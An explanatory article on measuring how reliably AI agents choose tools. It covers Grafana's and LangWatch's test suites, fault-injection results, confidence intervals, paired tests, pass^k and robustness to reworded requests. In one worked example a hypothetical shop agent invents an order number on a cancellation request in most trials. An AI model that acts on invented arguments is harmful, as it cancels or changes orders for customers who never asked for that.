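Grafana makes software for monitoring computer systems, and its MCP server lets agents search logs and look up users, among other things. The first tests, added in Grafana's *tests* (2025), ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One asked for the last ten log lines from any available source in Loki, Grafana's log database. To pass, the agent had to get through three steps:

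1. Its first response had to contain exactly one tool call, to list_datasources.
2. After the test code ran that call and returned the result, the next response had to contain exactly one call to query_loki_logs, with the right data source.
3. A judge model had to decide that the final reply contained real log data.

An agent that called the right tool and one other in the same response would fail this check but pass openstudio-mcp's. The request included an instruction to use only the necessary tools.

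Grafana later relaxed the rule. In its newer tests for Grafana's user and team tools, the expected tool only has to be among the calls. According to a comment in the newer Grafana log tests, models often find Loki by searching dashboards first. Anthropic had warned about this problem with fixed sequences of calls. One of the two log tests no longer names an expected tool, and judge models score the tool use and the reply instead.

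The developers also made some requests more explicit. They changed "Can you list the users in Grafana?" to a request for all users in the current organisation, with their user IDs, email addresses and roles. Because both the grader and the wording changed, an agent could score higher on the new tests without choosing tools any better.

Grafana's test code creates a temporary team with a random name before asking the agent for a list of teams, and the judge checks that the name appears in the reply. The model can't guess the name, so a correct reply is good evidence that the agent retrieved the data. The shop's developer could do the same with a made-up delivery date in the practice database.

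The README that came with the 2025 tests includes no pass rate. The code runs each test up to three times and counts one success as a pass, so an agent that succeeded half the time would pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* describes a separate public benchmark of 63 monitoring tasks. Its leaderboard ranks models and agents on those tasks and doesn't report a pass rate for the server's own tests.

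### Six requests from LangWatch

LangWatch's *Evaluating Tool Selection*, a tutorial from a company with software for monitoring LLM applications, uses a far smaller suite. It has three tools and six requests:

| Request, shortened | Expected calls | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|
| Email someone about the project update | send_email | none |
| What meetings do I have tomorrow? | get_calendar_events | get_calendar_events |
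| Set a reminder for my dentist appointment | create_reminder | create_reminder |
| Check next week's meetings and set a reminder for each | get_calendar_events, create_reminder | get_calendar_events |
| Look up my team's meetings and send everyone the agenda | get_calendar_events, send_email | get_calendar_events |
| Set a reminder for the client call and email the team to confirm | create_reminder, send_email | create_reminder, send_email |

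All six calls the model made were expected, so precision was high, but it missed three of the nine expected calls. It made only one of the three expected send_email calls, a recall of 0.33. LangWatch suggests that send_email may need a better description and that the model struggles to coordinate several tools.

Most of the missing calls have a simpler explanation: the model can't set a reminder for each meeting or send out an agenda until it has seen the calendar. Each test took about one to two seconds, which suggests that the code recorded only the model's first response. If so, looking up the calendar was correct, and the reminder or email might have followed once the model had the result. In the last request, where the reminder and the email didn't depend on each other, the model made both calls.

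The first request is different because it needs only one tool. But it doesn't include the content of the project update, so the model may have asked what to write. The table records only tool calls, not replies, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Before rewriting the description of send_email, a developer should read the missing reply and rerun the two dependent requests with a mocked calendar.

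### Breaking one part at a time

LangWatch's breakdown by tool pointed to a possible fault that an overall score would have hidden. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) deliberately broke a food-ordering agent to measure how much an overall score can hide. The agent is a real product of their company, Lumivate. Its suite has 238 tests in 23 groups, called slices, each covering one part of the software. The tests check the code around the language model, such as the rules for when to hand over to staff, and never call the model itself. All 238 passed before they broke the agent.

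The researchers replaced one component at a time with a broken version and ran the suite again:

| Fault | Tests in the slice | Change in the slice | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands over to staff | 16 | −50.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Detects no signals of intent | 20 | −25.0 | −4.2 |
| Security scan lets everything through | 19 | −63.2 | −5.0 |
| Never rejects off-topic requests | 11 | −36.4 | −1.7 |
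| Stops rewriting requests into standard terms | 15 | −80.0 | −5.9 |
| Never splits a request into smaller goals | 11 | −90.9 | −5.9 |
| Stops matching words to known items | 21 | −95.2 | −26.5 |

The small overall changes follow from arithmetic. If slice s has nₛ of the suite's N tests and its pass rate changes by Δₛ, then:

Overall change = Σ (nₛ / N) × Δₛ

Off-topic requests made up 11 of the 238 tests, so the 36.4-point drop in their pass rate lowered the overall rate by 1.7 points (11/238 × 36.4). Even if all 11 tests had failed, the overall rate would have dropped by only 4.6 points. The same arithmetic explains how openstudio-mcp met its target without edit_measure.

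Most faults stayed in their own slice, which was less predictable. The slice for the broken component fell furthest in five of the seven experiments and second furthest in the other two. The exception is the last row of the table, where nine slices changed. This makes sense because many other components rely on matching words to known items. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 16 tests for a Starbucks menu in Singapore, although the overall rate moved more because each slice was a larger share of a small suite.

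They say the small overall drops are easy to miss among run-to-run variation, but their own suite gives the same result every time and normally scores 100%, so one failure would stand out. The problem does affect suites that use a live model, such as openstudio-mcp's, where two of 90 rows changed between runs with no change to the code.

The suite has no tests for choosing tools. It reports that slice as "uncovered" instead of giving it 100%, which is good practice for any developer who reports results by group. After a batch of fixes to stop the agent from placing orders without confirmation, the agent failed to place confirmed orders in about half of the affected conversations. The overall score from a model judge hardly changed, and people found the fault only by reading the conversations. A tool-choice test that expected an order after the word "confirm" might have caught it.

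The researchers also reintroduced two real faults from the agent's history, and neither changed any test result. Reporting by slice therefore helped to locate faults only when the tests covered them.

### What the published results leave out

openstudio-mcp and LangWatch don't give an interval around their pass rates, though 123 of 129 could easily come from an agent whose true rate is a few points higher or lower. They also report few repeat runs. Run 4 is the only full run in openstudio-mcp's history marked as having no changes, and LangWatch shows one result per request. Zhang and colleagues don't need repeats to deal with a model's randomness, because their tests don't use one, but their results say nothing about the model's choices.

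None of these suites keeps some rows hidden from the developers while they improve the agent. In openstudio-mcp, "Add HVAC to the building" failed until the developers added the words "HVAC / heating and cooling" to the tool's description. The fix was sensible because engineers do say "HVAC", but the later pass is only weak evidence that the agent will pick the right tool when a request uses words nobody has tested.

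Published suites are also a self-selected sample. Their developers had time to build tests and were willing to show the results, and a team whose agent passed only 60% of its test cases would have less reason to publish. To their credit, openstudio-mcp's developers published their 24% experiment and their failed description edits. But the 95% result comes from one server, tested with one company's models on requests that its own developers mostly wrote, so it can't be treated as typical of other agents.

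## How much can a small table show about the true pass rate?

The shop's agent passed 18 of 20 rows. Nobody can directly measure its true pass rate, which is the share of all the requests it might get that it would handle correctly. An agent that gets 75% of requests right would pass at least 18 of 20 rows about 9% of the time. One that gets 95% right would pass 18 or fewer about 26% of the time. The shop's agent could therefore plausibly have a true pass rate as low as 75% or as high as 95%, and the full range may be wider.

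### What the rows are a sample of

The usual calculation assumes that the rows are random draws from a much larger set of requests, that each row is run once, and that the results are independent. Anthropic calls the larger set the "question universe". Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) also assume random draws in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, but acknowledge that real test examples may be hand-picked.

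*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a pass rate could measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions were chosen for the test. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

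For the shop, benchmark accuracy is the agent's true pass rate on these 20 messages, and it is uncertain only because results vary between runs. Generalized accuracy is the pass rate on the messages customers will send next week, which is what the owner cares about.

The developer picked the 20 rows by hand rather than at random, taking some from their own checks and some from complaints, and made a quarter of them no-call rows. If only one customer message in fifty needs no tool, the table gives those requests far too much weight, and correcting for that requires data on what customers send. The intervals below account only for chance in random sampling, so the uncertainty with hand-picked rows is at least as large as they show.

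### The interval for 18 of 20

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true pass rate in 95% of cases if the developer kept drawing new tables and repeating the calculation. The version in most textbooks relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With p as the observed pass rate and N as the number of rows, it is:

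p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

For 18 passes out of 20, p is 0.9 and the interval runs from 77% to 103%. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so this interval can't be right.

The formula is even less accurate when the agent passes every row. Then 1 − p is 0, so the expression under the root is 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. By this formula, 20 passes out of 20, or even 3 out of 3, would prove that the agent never fails.

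The trouble is that the formula estimates the uncertainty from the observed pass rate, which is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It considers each possible true rate θ and keeps the ones that the result doesn't contradict:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / N)

The spread on the right now depends on θ instead of p. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are:

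θ = (p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

If 18 of 20 cases pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 70% to 97%. The lower end can be checked by hand. If the true rate were 70%, the standard deviation of the observed rate would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 0.20, which is the distance from 70% to the observed 90%.

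When the agent passes everything, the lower end simplifies to N / (N + z²). For 20 rows, that is 20 / 23.84, or about 84%. Here are the two methods on results from earlier sections:

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, no-call rows: 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| Shop, call rows: 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Shop, all rows: 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
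| A perfect score: 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| openstudio-mcp, April run: 123 of 129 | 92% to 99% | 90% to 98% |

At 1,000 messages a day, the shop's interval corresponds to between about 30 and 300 wrong actions a day. The owner could reasonably launch the agent at 30 but not at 300.

### How often the intervals are right

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Its coverage is how often it actually does. With 20 rows and a true rate of 90%, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of about 88% for the textbook interval and about 96% for the Wilson interval. Most of the textbook interval's misses come from perfect scores, which the agent gets 12% of the time.

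Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation, where the true rate is known:

1. They drew 100 true pass rates at random, evenly between 0 and 1.
2. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 sets in all.
3. They calculated several kinds of interval for every set and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

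The textbook intervals were too narrow, especially for small sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For the shop's 18 passes and 2 failures, the Bayesian method gives a Beta(19, 3) distribution, whose middle 95% is again about 70% to 97%.

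Bowyer and colleagues also calculated intervals for a real tool-use test, LangChain's "typewriter" task, which has 20 questions, the same number as the shop's table. The model gets 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet, and must use them to spell out words. Some of the textbook intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, did no better. It draws thousands of new tables from the existing rows, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the pass rate varies between them. If all 20 rows passed, every new table contains only passes, so the interval again has zero width.

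Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods in the course of building evalstats, a free Python package that chooses one automatically. The simulated pass/fail data had 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and size. Arawjo also drew small random samples from the results of large benchmarks and counted the full benchmark's score as the truth. This is the coverage of intervals labelled 95%:

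| Rows | Data | Bootstrap | Textbook | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simulated | 69.4% | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| 15 | Real | 85.5% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 50 | Simulated | 87.8% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| 50 | Real | 93.6% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | Simulated | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| 100 | Real | 95.3% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

At 50 rows, bootstrap intervals missed the true rate in about 12% of the simulated cases and 6% of the real ones. The simulated data is harder partly because seven of its 12 rates are either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, where zero and perfect scores are common. The test is still fair, because a team about to release an agent hopes for a pass rate of 90% or higher. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 rows.

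There seems to be no good reason to use the textbook interval here. Bowyer and colleagues argue that even if it works well enough when its assumptions hold, the better methods are as easy to run and no worse on large samples. SciPy, a standard Python library, calculates a Wilson interval in one line of code. But a correct interval can still be too wide to be useful. evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 rows, so it would analyse the shop's 20-row table but not the five no-call rows separately.

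### How many passes support "at least 95%"?

The developer may want to turn the problem round and ask how large a table would support a given claim. Suppose the claim is that the agent gets at least 95% of requests right. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n passes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs this chance to be 5% or less, so that an agent below the standard would rarely get through:

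0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means 59 rows without a failure. The confidence level is a one-sided 95%, because the developer only wants to rule out rates that are too low. The same calculation for other claims gives:

| Claim about the true pass rate | Rows needed with no failures | Rows needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
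| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A perfect score on the shop's table wouldn't support even the weakest of these claims. It would support "at least 86%".

An agent with a true pass rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of passing every row of a 59-row table, so a team that requires a perfect score will often reject agents that meet its standard. A longer table that allows a few failures would reject fewer of them.

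The arithmetic also assumes that the developer hasn't tuned the agent to pass these rows. If the agent fails row 40 and the developer rewrites a tool description until that row passes, the table will show 59 passes but will no longer support the claim about the true pass rate. The developer needs 59 new rows to test the revised agent. Almost no team replaces the rows in a regression suite this way, because the suite is meant to rerun the same ones.

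299 rows is a lot of work for the shop if the claim covers every kind of request, but it may be worth it for a narrower claim, such as that fewer than 1% of vague messages lead the agent to cancel an order.

### Comparing two versions on the same rows

Suppose that the previous version of the shop's agent passed 16 rows and the new one passes 18. The two Wilson intervals, 58% to 92% and 70% to 97%, overlap heavily. Overlap is a poor test, though, because both versions faced the same rows, and some of the luck in the choice of rows affected them equally. Comparing the results row by row removes that shared luck:

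| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 16 | 0 |
| **Old version fails** | 2 | 2 |

Only the two rows that flipped help show which version is better, because the versions agree on the other 18. The exact McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the versions were equally good. In that case, each flipped row would be equally likely to favour either version. The chance that both rows would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, so this result is practically no evidence that one version is better.

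By convention, researchers call a difference significant when this chance, the p-value, is below 0.05:

| Rows that flip one way | Rows that flip the other way | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

At least six rows must flip, all in the same direction. That is a difference of 30 percentage points on a table of 20 rows and 12 points on a table of 50. If one row flips the other way, at least eight must flip in the original direction.

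Pairing the results by row does help. If one version passes 12 of 20 rows and the other passes the same 12 plus six more, the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.031. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two results as separate samples, gives 0.065. But a developer has to save the result for each row to use the paired test, and many published comparisons give only totals.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use a one-sided version of the test to check whether a model has become worse after changes that make it cheaper to run. This version counts only evidence of a decline, which halves the p-value, so five flips are enough. It is legitimate if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. Arawjo prefers a variant called mid-p, which gives half weight to the exact result observed and also needs five flips. Neither mid-p nor the exact test often finds small differences. In the simulations,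 the exact test found 28% of the real differences and mid-p found 33%. When the versions were equal, the exact test raised a false alarm in 1.0% of cases, well under the permitted 5%, and mid-p did so in 1.9%.

A p-value of 0.5 doesn't mean that the two versions are equally good, and the developer still has to pick one. An interval for the difference is more informative. The Bonett–Price method, which evalstats uses for paired results, adds one imaginary flip in each direction. With b and c as the two counts of flips, it calculates:

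p₁ = (b + 1) / (N + 2), p₂ = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

Difference = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (N + 2))

If two cases change from fail to pass and none change from pass to fail, the new version could be from 8 points worse to 26 points better. The simple Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues, which ignores the pairing, gives about an 80% probability that the new version is better. If both versions cost the same, it makes sense to ship the new one, but this evidence is too weak to claim that the prompt change worked.

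A small table is also weak evidence that nothing broke, because a test that finds no significant decline may have had too few rows to detect one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression testing of agents, therefore adds an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail. A version passes only if the test finds no significant decline and had enough rows to detect a decline large enough to matter. Suppose a change breaks 10% of requests and fixes none. The chance that at least six rows flip is about 1% with 20 rows, 38% with 50 and 94% with 100, so the verdict with 20 rows should nearly always be "inconclusive".

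A regression suite doesn't depend on that kind of test. The same change would break at least one of the 20 rows 88% of the time. If row 11 passed last week and fails today, the developer can read the transcript, rerun the row in case the failure was a fluke, and fix the fault without estimating a pass rate.

### Fifty rows that count as seventeen

Rewording the rows already in a table adds less information than writing new intents. A developer could turn 10 intents into 50 rows by wording each in 5 ways, but an agent that understands "Where is my order 4417?" will probably also understand "any news on 4417?". Anthropic gives the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Treating those questions as independent makes the error bars too small.

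The size of the loss depends on the correlation ρ between the results of two rows with the same intent. At 0, knowing one result says nothing about the other. At 1, all five wordings pass or fail together. With m rows per intent, the number of independent rows that would carry the same information is:

Effective rows = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For N = 50, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of rows is 50 / 3, or about 17. If the agent passed 45 of the 50 rows, the ordinary Wilson interval would be 79% to 96%. With 17 effective rows, it would be roughly 68% to 97%, slightly wider than the interval for the original 20. At a correlation of 1, the table would have only 10 effective rows, one per intent.

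This affects openstudio-mcp's result too, because its 129 rows test 43 operations in three wordings each, and one operation accounts for three of the six failures. If the other three failures each belong to a different operation, the correlation between results for wordings of the same operation is a little under 0.5, and the 129 rows give about as much information as 66 independent rows. The interval then widens from 90–98% to about 87–98%.

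Flips also cluster. If six rows flip and five of them are wordings of one refund request, the p-value of 0.031 is far too low, because the six flips are closer to two independent results than to six.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the usual error bar according to how strongly the rows in each group pass or fail together. This works when there are many groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that clustered errors also had the wrong coverage in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. With 10 intents, though, that would be a bootstrap on 10 items, which is far too few for a bootstrap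 to work.

The simplest solution for a small suite is to count intents instead of rows and to spend any extra time writing new intents. Rewordings are still useful for testing whether the agent handles different phrasing.

### Do 20 to 50 rows suffice?

Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks depends on early changes having large effects. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes starting with about 20 queries that represented real use. According to the article, a prompt tweak at that stage might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, a change large enough to detect with a few test cases. The article also reports that teams often delay testing because they believe only suites with hundreds of cases are useful.

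A table of 20 rows is enough to detect an improvement in pass rate from 30% to 80%, no matter which rows change. That improvement means going from 6 passes to 16. If the new version keeps all six old passes and gains ten, the McNemar p-value is 0.002. In the least favourable case, the new version fails four of the six rows that used to pass and gains 14 others, which gives a p-value of 0.031.

The argument for a small table gets weaker as the agent gets better. The software company Basedash used a benchmark of its own agent to test whether it could switch to a model that was 70% cheaper. The cheaper model scored 55.9% and the current one 63.1%. The team calculated that its benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so it couldn't tell a 7-point loss from noise. It had been explaining differences on its leaderboard that were too small for the benchmark to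 measure. Most of the changes it ships, such as edits to prompts and tool descriptions, are worth 1 to 3 points.

Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the power of a paired test, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Rearranged for 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, it says:

N ≈ 6.2 × (share of rows that flip) / (difference)²

If 10% of rows flip between versions, the developer needs about this many independent rows:

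| True difference | Rows needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 |
| 5 points | 250 |
| 3 points | 690 |
| 2 points | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 6,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many rows. Some of those rows are unnecessary. Kübler and colleagues show that removing rows on which the versions agree doesn't weaken the comparison. They recommend dropping rows on which the versions are unlikely to differ, and they nearly halved one large benchmark this way while keeping most of the informative questions. The shop's developer could leave out "Where is my order 4417?" when comparing two good models. The pass rate on the remaining rows would then be artificially low, so it couldn't be used to estimate reliability.

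Running the same rows more often can at best partly make up for a small table, because it averages out the variation between runs but adds no new requests. Averaging out that variation can also take many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Anthropic's advice is compatible with the statisticians' warnings. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks only as a start, and Bowyer and colleagues object to using the wrong error bars on small suites, not to the suites themselves. Both positions weigh against keeping a 20-row table once changes to the agent stop producing large effects.

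Of the three claims that a developer might make from a pass rate, the large-effects argument supports only the claim that the new version is better, and only while changes are still large. Regression testing doesn't depend on the argument, because it relies on individual rows. The argument doesn't support the claim that the agent is reliable. After the jump from 30% to 80%, the Wilson interval for 16 of 20 is still 58% to 92%, and the size of the improvement doesn't narrow it.

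The shop's developer can no longer use the table to show another improvement. The current agent fails only two rows, so a new version can fix at most two, and even a perfect score would give a p-value of 0.5. The developer would need to add at least four more rows that the current agent gets wrong.

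## Does a pass hold when the test is repeated, reworded or given more tools?

The shop agent's 18 passes come from a single run, with one wording per row and six tools available. Changing any of these can turn a pass into a failure, and real customers will repeat and reword the same requests.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose the developer runs row 18 ("Cancel my order") ten times. The agent correctly asks for the order number in three trials and invents a number in the other seven. One way to summarise this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials passes. Another is pass^k, the probability that all k trials pass. If c of n trials passed, the usual estimates are:

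pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Ten trials contain 120 groups of three. If three of the ten trials pass, 85 of those groups include at least one pass, so pass@3 is 71%. Only one group contains all three passes, so pass^3 is 0.8%. For a whole suite, the developer averages the estimates over the rows.

pass@k makes sense when someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, as with code that has its own tests. It's a poor measure for the shop, because a customer gets one attempt and a later success doesn't bring back a stranger's cancelled order. Grafana's rule of one success in three tries is pass@3 under another name.

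Raising the observed pass rate to the power k, instead of using the pass^k formula, gives results that are too high on average. If a row's true pass rate is 90%, its true pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With ten trials, estimates average 55% with the shortcut and 43% with the formula. A single estimate from the formula is still very rough, since ten passes out of ten give 100%, nine give 20% and eight give 2%.

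### Two agents with the same pass rate

A 90% pass rate could come from either of these agents:

| | Passes every row 90% of the time | Always passes 18 rows, always fails 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 81% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 66% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |

Running the table once doesn't show which agent is consistent. Running it a second time probably will, because the inconsistent agent will give a different result on three or four of the 20 rows, while the other will repeat all its results.

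If customers' requests resembled the table, both agents would take the same number of wrong actions, but the consistent agent's failures are easier to deal with. The same two requests fail every time, so the developer can find them and either fix them or send those customers to staff. With the inconsistent agent, row 11 can pass in testing and fail the next day. If eight customers send that request, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets the wrong action.

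### Why more trials don't replace more rows

Repeating a row also makes the pass rate more precise, but only up to a point. Let M be the number of rows, n the number of trials per row, and θᵢ the agent's true pass rate on row i. If the rows are random draws from a larger set of requests, then:

Variance of the pass rate = (1/M) × [variance of θᵢ between rows + (average of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)) / n]

The part divided by n comes from chance in individual trials and shrinks as the developer adds more of them. The variance between rows comes from chance in which requests ended up in the table, so it shrinks only when M grows.

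Here is the standard error, the square root of the variance, for the two agents:

| | 20 rows, run once | 20 rows, run 8 times | 160 rows, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every row 90% of the time | 6.7 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Always passes or always fails a row | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |

Real agents fall somewhere in between, so for the same 160 model requests, new rows are never worse than repeats and usually better, although somebody has to write them. The exception is when a developer only wants to know the agent's accuracy on these exact 20 requests, because only repeats make that estimate more precise.

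Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, studied how many trials it takes to rank models on a fixed set of questions. They ran 11 models 80 times each on four sets of maths competition problems, then resampled the trials to see how soon each measure settled on the ranking from all 80. On one set, pass@k measures needed about 70 trials on average, compared with about 44 for the plain average over trials. On another, they needed about 49, compared with about 27. On the other two sets, pass@k often never settled. This is a good reason not to compare two versions of the shop's agent by pass@k.

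Hariri and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate that gives the same ranking as the average and adds a measure of uncertainty. It is less suitable as a pass rate because it starts by treating every possible pass rate on each row as equally likely. A row that passes its only trial therefore gets an estimate of 2/3, and the shop's 18 passes out of 20 would become 63%. With eight trials per row, the distortion is much smaller.

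### Princeton's reliability tests

The most detailed public data on repeated runs comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant on browsing the web and working with files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known grading errors. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied because of rounding differences and changing server load, and they could vary more at a higher temperature.

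Their measure of outcome consistency, with p̂ₜ as the observed pass rate on task t and T as the number of tasks, is:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it passes all five runs or fails all five. Four passes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The project's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, until readers spotted the mistake.

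Overall reliability is the average of three scores. Consistency combines outcomes with the agent's actions and costs. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness covers failed tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. Here are results for the airline tasks, from the leaderboard's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for Google's models, *Provider*:

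| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose quickly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The leaderboard's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks.

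That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as reliable. Outcome consistency is designed to be independent of accuracy, so an agent can score well by failing consistently. In the tracker's overall table, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, and one with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.81.

The airline results for OpenAI's two models show how much this matters. The paper describes five runs per task, but the percentages only fit three, since 79.5% is 62 passes out of 78 and no whole number of passes out of 130 gives it. With three runs, the published scores imply:

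| Tasks (of 26) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Failed every time | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The improvement in outcome consistency amounts to a single task, but pass^3 rose from about 48% to about 71%, a big improvement for anyone who needs the agent to work every time. Pass^k is the better metric for deciding whether to release an agent, while outcome consistency is more useful for working out whether failures will be easy to reproduce.

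The same figures show that repeating the tasks adds little precision. For GPT-5.5, about 40% of the variance comes from differences between trials and the rest from differences between tasks. With 26 tasks, the standard error of its accuracy is 7.9 points after one run and would stay at 6.2 points or more however many runs were added. Adding 17 new tasks and running every task once would reduce the error by about as much as unlimited repetition.

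Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This is another reason to avoid EXACT matching on rows with several calls, because a harmless change of order can make a row pass in one run and fail in the next. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which would fit the varying order of their actions.

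### Rewording the request

An agent that picks the right tool for "Where is my order 4417?" a hundred times in a row may still pick the wrong one when a customer writes "any news on 4417?". *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency across repeats and robustness to rewording as separate dimensions of reliability, and notes that τ-bench's repeated runs cover only consistency.

Software testers check robustness with invariance tests, in which they change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then check that the answer stays the same. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, made these tests popular. For example, if a program rates tweets about airlines as positive or negative, replacing one city with another shouldn't change the rating. CheckList also has tests in which the answer should change in a known way.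 The shop's rows 11 and 18, the cancellation with and without an order number, are a test of this kind.

For tool calls, the details that become arguments have to survive the rewording. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) has a language model paraphrase each request with instructions not to change any names, numbers, dates or places. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) goes beyond paraphrases. Its kinds of change, applied to row 1, might look like this:

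| Change | Request | Expected call |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Any news on 4417? | Same |
| Extra context | 4402 came yesterday, thanks. Where is 4417? | Same |
| Late correction | Where is 4402? Sorry, I meant 4417 | Same |
| Vague detail | Where is the thing I bought last week? | None (ask which order) |

Making a detail in a request vague leaves the correct response unchanged only if the agent can find that detail elsewhere. *ToolRobustBench* ensures that it can, so its vague requests work as invariance tests. The shop's agent can't find an order number elsewhere, so the correct response changes when the request leaves the number vague.

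Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and calculated:

Prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1

GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 on the airline tasks, so its accuracy fell from 60% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.92 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.84. Across both benchmarks, the 15 models range from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of them scored higher when one in five tool calls or other operations was made to fail than when requests were reworded. This weakness is serious for the shop, because its customers reword requests far more often than its order system breaks.

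Format changes usually did less harm than paraphrasing. Both of the newer Gemini models scored 1.00 on the airline tasks after parameters were renamed and the formats of dates and responses were changed. GPT-5.5 was an exception, losing nothing from paraphrasing but about 8% of its accuracy from the format changes.

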